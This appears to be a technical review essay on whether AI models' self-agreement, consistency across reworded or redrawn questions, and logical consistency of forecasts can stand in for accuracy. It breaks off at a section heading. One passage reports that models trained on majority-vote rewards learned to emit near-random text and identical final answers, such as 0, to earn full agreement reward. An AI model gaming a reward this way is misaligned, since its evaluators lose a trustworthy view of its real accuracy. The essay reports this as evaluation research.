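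Errors were already concentrated without reasoning. GPQA questions have three wrong options, so evenly scattered errors would give an index of 0.33. The two Qwen3 models scored 0.61 and 0.65 with reasoning off, and 0.74 and 0.77 with it on. Concentrated errors may well explain why agreement was such a poor guide in Bahuguna's experiment. Althoubi suggests reasoning as the explanation, but that experiment did not use reasoning models, so long reasoning cannot have concentrated the errors.

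Overall, reasoning did little harm to voting because it also made errors rarer. Voting is most likely to fail on questions where fewer than half the samples are correct. These made up an average of 37% of questions without reasoning and 14% with it across the ten comparisons. On MATH-500, voting raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4% without reasoning and from 94.8% to 96.4% with it. In both cases, voting removed a little under a third of the errors.

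Voting may work less well for reasoning models on the questions still at risk. When only a minority of the samples were correct, the vote picked the right answer 9.8% of the time for the reasoning models in the study and 14.4% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Self-agreement also became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.95 without reasoning and 0.92 with it on MATH-500, and 0.87 without and 0.81 with it on the other four benchmarks together.

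These scores are still high, much higher than Ding's correlations might suggest. One reason is that multiple-choice tests reward lucky guesses, which no measure of agreement can distinguish from unlucky ones. Google's Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of GPQA questions right. If it solved some questions and guessed at random on the rest, it solved about 18%, and more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Althoubi calculates that, under that assumption, even an ideal confidence score could reach an AUROC of only 0.735; self-agreement reached 0.605.

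### Errors that never vary

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) studies the extreme case, in which a model repeats the same error every time. It classes an error as self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing, and as inconsistent otherwise. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors but only 0.46 for self-consistent ones. Across four models and two datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

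A score below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to look more certain than right ones. This can happen because some correct answers vary a little, while the wrong answers in this test hardly vary. The drop is partly due to the experiment's design, since Tan and colleagues chose errors that vary little and then tested a detector that relies on variation. How much it matters in practice depends on how common such errors are. If the correct answers stay the same, the overall AUROC is the average of the scores for the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is. For Llama-3.1-8B, it would be 0.84 if 10% of the errors were self-consistent, 0.67 if half were, and 0.50 if 90% were.

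That share seems to grow as models improve. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. An unchanged detector could therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve, because better models make fewer of the errors it can detect.

Questions about popular misconceptions are an obvious place to look for self-consistent errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly, and reported an AUROC of 0.58. Wrong answers had higher average entropy than correct ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the two groups overlapped too much for the score to separate them well.

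Methods that do not rely on variation among answers performed better. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict errors from Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations. It scored 0.79 on self-consistent errors in the science questions, and 0.87 when it could also use activations from a second model, which rarely made the same errors. But the classifier must be trained on answers already marked right or wrong, so the method depends on reference answers.

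The apparent certainty of an answer also depends on the sampling temperature. If a model chooses between two one-word answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. This raises self-agreement without changing what the model has learned. Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. But *HACK* (2025) found that when Mistral models sampled at 0.5 instead of 1, semantic entropy rated more of the models' false answers as certain. A threshold chosen at one temperature may not suit another.

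### What an evaluator can still use

Low self-agreement is a useful warning that answers may be wrong, but a model can also agree with itself on a wrong answer. Corrada-Emmanuel's reasoning about two experts partly explains this asymmetry. If a question has one correct answer and ten sampled answers split four, three and three, at most four can be right. Average self-agreement is therefore an upper limit on the average accuracy of single answers, sometimes a very loose one. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, the limit was 89%, but its actual accuracy was 47%.

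Agreement also helps decide how many samples to draw. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stops sampling once a consensus has formed needed about 20 samples per question instead of 50 for the same error rate. Bahuguna tested a similar rule that draws eight samples, accepts the most common answer if at least 75% agree, and otherwise votes over 64. With Qwen2.5-7B, this rule used 63% as many samples as always voting over 64, and its accuracy was within 0.1 points of the full vote's. Both rules work as long as further samples would seldom change the result, whether or not that result is correct.

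Turning agreement into better answers is harder. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by their apparent confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote, and weighted voting almost always produced the same answer as the majority vote.

Passing uncertain questions to another model only helps if that model does better on them. Ding simulated a system that started with a cheap GPT-4.1 model and passed questions with low agreement to a more expensive one. At best, the system answered 36% of questions correctly, whereas GPT-4.1 mini alone answered 40%. The system did worse because it sent the hardest questions to GPT-4.1, which was more confident than mini but no more accurate.

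## Agreement when the question is reworded or redrawn

Repeating a question cannot reveal a bias that affects every sample, such as the option-order effect Ding found. Evaluators can look for such biases by changing the input in ways that should not change the right answer. They might paraphrase the question, reorder the options, translate the text into French, or redraw a chart in a different style. They then measure how often the answers match, after allowing for the change. If shuffling moves "Paris" from option A to option C, a model that answers A before and C after is consistent.

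Agreement between a model's answers to reworded or redrawn versions of a question measures quality only under two assumptions. The change must preserve the question's meaning, so that the right answer stays the same. The model's errors must also depend on the wording, order or appearance of the input, so that when it gets one version wrong, it answers another version differently.

If the first assumption fails, the check penalises good models. Suppose one rewording in ten accidentally changes the right answer. A model that is always right would give matching answers to a question and its three rewordings only 73% of the time.

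If the second assumption fails, the check passes bad answers. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and an evaluator discards every question where rewording changes the answer. If rewording changes 5% of the right answers, the result depends on how many wrong answers it changes:

| Wrong answers that change | Answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Error rate among answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
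| 90% | 865 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 40% | 915 | 60 | 6.6% |
| 0% | 955 | 100 | 10.5% |

The model looks most consistent in the last row, where the filter makes the error rate slightly worse.

### Ten kinds of change to financial questions

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested the second assumption on 800 financial questions with known answers. The questions came from two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam, the Chartered Market Technician (CMT) exam, and FinQA, a set that requires calculations from financial tables. The judged models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

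The researchers applied up to ten kinds of change to each question, with three variants of each kind. Some kinds changed only the answer options, while others paraphrased or translated the question or added irrelevant text. One kind negated the question, so the scoring had to account for the change in the right answer. A language model wrote the variants, and another checked them and passed 98.8%. The evidence that the variants preserved meaning therefore comes mostly from the second model's check.

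Each observation covers one question under one kind of change, in one of six combinations of judged, writing and checking models. The consistency score is 1 if the answers to the original and its variants all match, and 0 if they all differ. The 23,170 observations divide as follows:

| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
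| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Inconsistency is a useful warning, because inconsistent answers were wrong about six times as often as consistent ones. Keeping only the consistent answers would cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. But this would still leave 60% of the errors and discard about two right answers for every wrong one.

A stricter threshold would barely help. For multiple-choice questions, the score is 1 − H/log n, where H is the entropy of the answers and n is the number of answers. If three of four answers match, the score is only 0.59, so any threshold between 0.6 and 1 requires all four to match. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 has no effect.

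Zhang and colleagues also report that in 77.7% of the consistent errors, every variant received the same wrong answer. This figure seems to reflect the question format. It corresponds to 942 observations, exactly the number of consistent errors in the three multiple-choice sets, and the remaining 271 match the number from FinQA. Most of the FinQA errors apparently had perfect consistency scores too, so when the study counted identical answers, it may have treated equivalent numbers as different because they were written differently. If so, 77.7% is an underestimate.

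The share of errors that were consistent ranged from 48% on the easier CFA exam to 83% on FinQA. The higher share on FinQA is surprising, because wrong answers can vary more when the model must supply a number than when it picks an option. Perhaps the FinQA errors came from choosing the wrong figure or formula, which rewording would not correct. Faulty answer keys could also inflate the count of consistent errors, as they may have on GPQA.

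Changing the kind of variant would not solve the problem. For both models and every kind except negation, 3.5% to 9.7% of observations were consistent but wrong. The study scored each kind separately, so these figures don't show how many errors would go undetected if all ten were used together. Adding a second model would not catch every error either. Of the 4,264 items both models answered, both were wrong on 282, and on 159 of those both were also consistent. If their errors were independent, the models would have shared about 45 errors.

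The number of observations makes these results look more precise than they are, because one difficult question can contribute dozens of errors. The questions all come from finance, and Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample before relying on a consistency filter in a new field. If 5.8% of 400 labelled answers from the kept set were wrong, the margin of error would be about 2.3 percentage points.

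### Redrawing charts whose answers are known

One way to satisfy the first assumption is to use charts. A program draws a chart from a table of numbers, so it can redraw the same numbers with different colours, fonts or software, and can also calculate the right answer to a question about them. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) generated 1,050 charts this way, drew each one eight times, and tested three small open models that can read images, all from 2024 or early 2025.

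Combining the answers to the eight drawings raised accuracy by 5.5 to 6.1 percentage points over using a single drawing, while asking eight times about the same drawing changed it by −0.8 to +1.3 points. Agreement across drawings also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, which is 0.06 to 0.16 higher than for agreement on a single drawing. Many of the errors therefore depended on surface form, but not all of them, since 8% to 14% of the answers were still wrong where agreement was nearly complete.

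Most cosmetic changes had little effect. Changing the plotting library, the software that draws the chart, had the largest. Two drawings of the same chart led to different answers 46% of the time if they came from different libraries, and 36% if they came from the same one. Labels on the bars had the next-largest effect, about four points. Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that switching libraries is less purely cosmetic than changing colours, because it preserves the data but may make them harder to read.

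A software bug showed how much the result depended on drawing the charts with two different libraries. A space in a folder name stopped one library from working, and the generator silently drew every chart with the other. With the bug, agreement predicted correctness worse than the probabilities the models gave their own words, for all three models. After the fix, agreement predicted it better than those probabilities for two models and about equally well for the third. An evaluator should therefore check both that the variants mean the same thing and that they differ in the intended way.

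### How much agreement would guarantee a right answer

Khanbayov and Kurban derive a level of agreement above which the most common answer must be right. Let p be the probability that the model answers correctly when shown a random drawing of a chart, and b the probability that it gives its most common wrong answer. Suppose the wrong answers spread over at least L alternatives, in the sense that no single one accounts for more than 1/L of them:

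b ≤ (1 − p) / L

If the most common answer is wrong, agreement equals b. Since 1 − p cannot exceed 1, agreement is then at most 1/L. So if agreement is above 1/L, the most common answer must be right.

Agreement above 33% is enough if L is 3, but it must exceed 50% if L is 2. If L is 1, all the wrong answers may be the same, so even complete agreement guarantees nothing. L is always 1 for yes/no questions, because they have only one possible wrong answer.

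L need not be a whole number. If a model gets all eight drawings wrong and six of its answers match, L is 8/6, or 1.33. In cases where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was 1.33 for two of the models and 1.50 for the third, so the thresholds are 0.75 and 0.67 respectively.

Those thresholds describe a typical case, so an evaluator should not treat them as guarantees. A guarantee needs a value of L that holds for every question. In 27% to 31% of the cases with a wrong majority, L was exactly 1, so no level of agreement would have been safe across the whole set.

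Calculating L requires knowing which answers are wrong. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest measuring it on generated charts and then applying the threshold to charts without labels. This assumes that errors spread the same way on both sets of charts, and the study did not test real charts.

Agreement among a few samples also overstates the underlying probability on average, because chance helps decide which answer is most common. If a model gives one answer half the time and three others 20%, 20% and 10% of the time, agreement averages 0.67 with two samples and 0.54 with eight. An evaluator who compares agreement from a few samples with 1/L will therefore accept some answers whose underlying probability is below that threshold.

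### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can use agreement as a training target as well as a score. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions without their answers. The model answers each question 64 times. Answers that match the most common one get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

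*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward pushes the probability of the most common answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and spreads its errors over six other answers, training should raise its accuracy on that question towards 100%. If all its errors fall on one answer, accuracy should drop towards zero, although self-agreement rises to 1 in both cases.

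Zuo and colleagues reported that accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 12.9% to 40.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 5 to 20 points for five other models. On GPQA, where wrong answers can vary less, the same six models' scores changed by −1.4 to +4.9 points, which fits the theory.

The paper's own explanation is less convincing. On AIME, the majority answer was at first right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the wrong majority answer and correctly received zero reward. But rewards can be mostly correct even when only wrong answers receive a positive one. If 10 of 100 answers match a wrong majority, two are right and 88 are wrong in other ways, then 88% of the rewards are correct, but the only answers with a positive reward are the 10 that match the wrong majority.

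The gains must therefore come partly from questions where the vote was right, and partly from changes that help on all questions. One such change may be that the model more often finishes its answer before reaching the length limit. On the easiest problems in MATH-500, a smaller Qwen model with a limit of 3,072 tokens (words or parts of words) rose from 26% to 71% accuracy as its average response shrank from 2,339 to 624 tokens. Training can also do more than reinforce answers that already had a majority. On another competition, the trained model's single answers were over 20 points more accurate than its majority votes had been before training.

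Habits that earn rewards on every question can also be harmful. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that with longer training, agreement suddenly jumped while accuracy on separate test questions collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a physics problem and earned the full reward because all its answers agreed.

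Warning signs may appear before a collapse. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME questions and found that agreement rose much faster with majority-vote rewards than with rewards based on the true answers. A developer without the true answers couldn't make this comparison and would see only that agreement was improving.

Khanbayov and Kurban also trained one of their models on its own majority answers for five chart types, holding out two others. Majority-vote accuracy fell in all five runs of the experiment, by 4 to 21 points on the trained types and 10 to 27 points on the held-out types. Accuracy on a single drawing also fell in every run for the held-out types, by 8 to 19 points, but for the trained types it rose by a point or less in two runs. Kaya and colleagues had earlier reported gains on nine benchmarks from a similar method with ordinary images.

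The theory explains only part of this loss. Making a model more confident in its existing majority answers should leave the majority vote unchanged. Since the vote became less accurate even on the trained chart types, training must also have changed which answers were most common. The fine-tuning itself, which used only 250 charts per run, may be the cause. Training the same model on the true answers would help separate the two effects.

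Several differences could explain why some experiments showed gains and others losses. Wrong answers were scattered on the competition mathematics questions but concentrated on the charts. Zuo and colleagues updated the majority answers as the model improved, but the chart experiment trained on a fixed set. Training length also matters, because a run that ends before the collapse can show a gain. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the conditions for success as unsettled and asks whether the reward errors across a batch of questions have something in common. Wrong votes that push a model in unrelated directions might largely cancel out, but a reward for always answering 0 pushes it the same way every time.

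Some proposed remedies use outside evidence, and others don't. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the chance variation in a vote from the bias that would remain with unlimited samples. It concludes that the bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision, and its method addresses only the variation. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead checks answers with external tools, so a popular wrong answer isn't necessarily rewarded. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another safeguard that intervenes when right answers start to disappear from the vote, but whose reward still depends on the model's own answers.

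If a model was trained on consensus, high self-agreement may show only that the training worked, just as a high score may for a translation system tuned to the metric used to score it. In all five runs of the chart experiment, agreement became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on the chart types the model was trained on.

### Requiring answers to be consistent and correct

Consistency is still valuable when an evaluator also has the right answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026),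 so the right answer can differ within a family. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, so a model that miscounts the mugs in the same way every time fails that family.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but passed only 85.8% of families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of questions correctly on a single attempt and passing 92.4% of families. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed only about 70% of families (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70), so its errors must cluster in a small number of families.

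Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% and miscounted objects 23%. These figures come from a deliberately difficult set of questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, so failure rates on ordinary easy questions are probably lower.

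## Logical consistency checks on forecasts

Evaluators cannot check a forecast about 2028 against the outcome in time to help anyone choose a model today. They can test models on past events instead, but the training data may include the outcomes. They can also ask several logically linked questions and check whether the forecasts are consistent. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a football World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

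### Chess positions and bail decisions

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed consistency checks for models whose answers people cannot grade, perhaps because the models are better at the task than any person. Each check relies on a rule that the correct answers to related inputs must obey. If a model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the rule doesn't show which.

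A clear case of inconsistency is Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Yet Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 for 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move Leela recommended.

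Searching eight times as many positions per evaluation cut the number of Leela's consistency failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The measured failure rate also depends on how the evaluator chooses test positions. A program that evolved positions to produce inconsistent evaluations found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, to make bail decisions. For 78 of 1,560 suspects (5%), the model refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. They suggest that contradictions were fairly rare because each case had only a few features, so the model could apply a simple rule. A model that applies a simple rule will make consistent decisions even if the rule is bad.

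### A trader who cannot lose

Fluri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency for each check, which made the results hard to combine. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures every inconsistency the same way, as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that they cannot both win. If each forecast is the price of a bet that pays 1.00 if the party wins, a trader can sell both bets for 1.20 and pay out at most 1.00, for a guaranteed profit of at least 0.20. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of forecasts allows no Dutch book exactly when some probability distribution fits all of them.

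If prices never moved, the trader could repeat the bets and make unlimited profit. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume a market that adjusts its prices as the trader bets. Moving a price from f to p earns log p − log f if the event happens, and log(1 − p) − log(1 − f) if it doesn't. The violation score V is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee:

V = max over new prices of (min over possible outcomes of total profit)

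The minimum covers only the outcomes that logic allows. In the election example, the trader does best by moving both prices from 0.60 to 0.50. The trader then loses 0.182 on the party that wins and gains 0.223 on the party that loses, so V is 0.041. If neither party wins, the trader earns more.

For an event with forecast a and its negation with forecast b, the formula becomes:

V = −2 log[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

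V is zero when a and b add up to 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points but score 0.057, because the logarithm penalises gaps near certainty more heavily. Paleka and colleagues also use a measure they call frequentist, which compares each contradiction with the random noise expected from a forecaster who estimates probabilities by simulating the world 400 times.

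### Ten checks and the later results

To test whether consistency predicts accuracy, Paleka and colleagues needed questions with known results. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All the questions were about events in mid-2024, after the tested models' training data ended. They also created 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028.

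GPT-4o combined these questions into linked sets. For example, it used one question about a US law on AI in energy management and another about a Canadian AI policy to write a third about whether both would happen before 2028. A language model also rated how relevant the paired questions were to each other, to avoid combining unrelated topics, such as SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another automated step rejected sets with faulty logic. The forecasters then answered every question separately.

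Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The forecasters in the study used eight models from 2024, with and without written reasoning. In the table, a positive correlation means that forecasters with smaller violations had better Brier scores. The last column shows whether a forecaster who always answers 50% would pass.

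| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news | Always 50% passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A + (not A) = 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| And | (A and B) is no likelier than A or B alone, and at least A + B − 100% | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
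| Or | (A or B) is at least as likely as each alone, and at most A + B | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| And-or | A + B = (A or B) + (A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| But | (A or B) = A + (B without A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Conditional | A × (B given A) = (A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Two-step conditional | A × (B given A) × (C given A and B) = (A, B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| Expected evidence | A = the average of (A given B) and (A given not B), weighted by the chance of B | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
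| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

On the news questions, the three checks with the highest correlations are the three that a forecaster would fail by always answering 50%. This makes sense, because a forecaster who knows nothing can pass the others by staying near 50%. The pattern is weaker on the questions from forecasting sites, where the "but" check had a correlation of only 0.20.

These correlations are uncertain. Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters that did worse than random guessing, which left at most 14. With so few, a correlation of 0.62 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.87, even ignoring that many of the forecasters used the same underlying model. General ability may also explain part of the relationship, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38,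 not far below the correlations for all ten checks. The frequentist measure had higher correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66.

### Consistent but wrong

If two forecasts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, whatever model produced them. This assumes only that the questions are well formed. For example, a question and its negation must have the same deadline and the same rules for deciding the result.

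The contradiction may appear only when forecasts from different models are combined. In an example from *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026), four specialist models each estimated the chance that the largest IPO by a US AI startup in 2026 would come from a particular sector, without seeing the other three questions. The four sectors covered every possibility, but the forecasts added up to 250%.

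Among the systems tested, those with fewer contradictions tended to forecast better, but logic does not guarantee this. A forecaster who gives 90% to every outcome that fails to happen and 10% to its negation has a violation score of zero on the negation check, because the two forecasts add up to 100%, but a Brier score of 0.81. Someone who always says 50% also has a violation score of zero, with a Brier score of 0.25. So does someone who gives 90% to every outcome that does happen and 10% to its negation, with a Brier score of 0.01. The negation check gives the same result when every outcome's probability is swapped with that of its negation, just as two models' agreement rate stays the same when all of their yes/no answers are reversed.

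Other checks would catch some bad forecasters. If the sensible forecasts for two events are 10% each and 1% for both together, the mirror-image forecasts are 90%, 90% and 99%, which fail the "and" check. But no set of checks can catch every bad forecaster. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) describes a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts are consistent because they fit a probability distribution that assigns all the probability to one outcome.

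Ranking forecasters by consistency assumes that whatever makes them inaccurate also makes them contradict themselves. This is true of random noise in the forecasts, but not of a false belief that affects all the related forecasts in the same way.

### Tuning a forecaster for consistency

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve forecasts by removing contradictions. Their ArbitrageForecaster asks a model a question and a related one, such as its negation, then replaces the answers with the consistent prices that the trader would choose. It can repeat this for several rounds, treating the corrected forecaster as the new starting point. Using all ten checks for four rounds would have cost about $2,500 per question, so they tested only three checks, on GPT-4o mini. The table shows average violations and Brier scores on news questions after four rounds:

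| Tuned on | Negation violation | Conditional violation | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Tuning on negation nearly eliminated violations of that check, but it doubled the conditional violations and made the forecasts less accurate. Tuning on the other two checks made forecasts slightly more accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that tuning did not reliably improve forecasts or make them more consistent on other checks. The average over all ten checks still follows the Brier score fairly closely in this table, but the negation check does not, so an evaluator who measured only negation would have chosen one of the two worst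 forecasters.

Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but large paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

This seems to contradict Kotawala's proof that moving a set of forecasts to the nearest consistent set improves their expected Brier score, provided the outcomes obey the assumed logic. In the election example, if one party wins, changing the forecasts from 60% each to 50% each improves the score from 0.26 to 0.25.

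The two results are compatible because the guarantee covers the average score over all the linked questions, while Paleka and colleagues scored only the original ones. Suppose a model gives 90% to an event and 40% to its negation. The nearest consistent forecasts are 75% and 25%. If the event happens, the average Brier score improves from 0.085 to 0.0625, but the score on the original question worsens from 0.01 to 0.0625. If GPT-4o mini is worse at forecasting negated questions, using those forecasts to correct its original ones could easily make the original ones less accurate.

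Kotawala's proviso about the questions also matters in practice. The correction clearly improved Brier scores for negations, "and" questions and complete lists of outcomes, but for "or" questions the gain was only 0.0027 and could be due to chance. Kotawala attributes the small gain to a few questions whose recorded results contradicted the assumed logic.

Consistency training may work better when it includes some correct answers. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) trained small language models on factual claims with one penalty for exploitable contradictions and another based on labelled answers. Together, the penalties removed the contradictions and raised factual accuracy above a control model's. But a meaningful share of the improvement on negations came from the labels, so the experiment does not show that consistency training works without them.

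### Does consistency still track accuracy?

Some simple checks no longer separate current models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models on questions from Kalshi, a prediction market, and measured how often the forecasts for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to about 100%. Every model scored between 0.993 and 0.996. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest but had the worst Brier score, 0.303. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best Brier score, 0.184, and a consistency score of 0.995.

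A second check in the same study tested whether models gave a lower or equal probability to harder conditions, such as a bitcoin price above $220,000 rather than $200,000. These scores varied more, from 0.901 to 0.999. Grok-3 Mini had the lowest consistency score, but its Brier score of 0.189 was among the best.

Training a model to forecast accurately can make it more consistent on some checks and less consistent on others. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 forecasting questions, rewarding correct predictions and well-judged probabilities. Its forecasts became more accurate, and average violations on the 2028 questions from Paleka and colleagues fell by 15%. Violations fell by 75% on the "and" check but rose by 46% on the negation check, where consistency again moved in the opposite direction to accuracy.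 The paper's main text gives the overall improvement as 44%, which does not match its detailed results.

Andrews and Sarkar found a much stronger relationship when they tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. For each of 100 stock-date pairs, they asked for 14 probabilities about the next day's return, each in a separate query. They then calculated the largest profit per unit staked that a trader could guarantee at fixed prices. The election example scores 0.10 on this measure.

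The rank correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.91. But inconsistency varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Inconsistency could therefore help rank these models by accuracy, but it gives little indication of how much their accuracy differs. The accuracy ranking is also uncertain, since only 32 of the 105 pairs of models had clearly different Brier scores.

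Memorisation might account for some of the correlation. Several models' training data extended beyond the test dates, and a model that remembered the actual returns would be both consistent and accurate. The study also covers only stock returns, so the relationship may be weaker for elections or wars.

Consistency is also distinct from calibration, the property that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found that common methods for improving calibration left logical violations unchanged. Models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time.

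A model's consistency also depends on how the evaluator asks the questions. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly consistent when it answered all 14 questions in one query. It could then make the numbers add up without knowing any more about the stock. Irrelevant remarks, such as telling the model that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made its forecasts less consistent, and the most disruptive remarks increased inconsistency about tenfold.

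Repeating each question would not have revealed these contradictions. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B every question five times, 95% of its answers were the same every time.

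## Checking a claim against its negation

A model that accepts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues count such contradictions to prove that two models share errors, which requires almost no assumptions about the models. Contrast-Consistent Search, another method, searches a model's internals for something that gives opposite answers to a claim and its negation, and assumes that this is the model's representation of truth. This assumption is much stronger, and it often fails.

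### Errors that two models provably share

Gorbett and colleagues ask two models, separately, whether "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" is true and whether "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" is true. If both models accept both claims, an evaluator knows that both have accepted a false one, even without being able to compare the numbers.

A model can accept the false claim in two ways. It can accept both claims (A), or it can accept the false one and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip (F). With two models there are four combinations, so the rate of false agreement, the share of pairs where both models accept the false claim, is

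false agreement = P(A₁, A₂) + P(A₁, F₂) + P(F₁, A₂) + P(F₁, F₂)

An evaluator can measure the first term, the rate at which both models accept both claims, without labels. The other terms can't be negative, so false agreement must be at least this high. Gorbett and colleagues call this minimum the "consistency floor".

In their example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those pairs, both models also accept the true claim, which proves a shared error. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, so the evaluator can't distinguish their answers from correct ones. The evaluator can therefore prove that the models share errors on at least 6% of pairs, but the actual figure is 10%.

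The answers also give an upper limit, which is the share of pairs where both models accept the same claim. If they do so in 90 of the 100 pairs, false agreement could be anywhere from 6% to 90%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no tighter limits are possible without further assumptions, because swapping the true and false claims in a pair doesn't change any of the models' answers.

### Results from 15 open models

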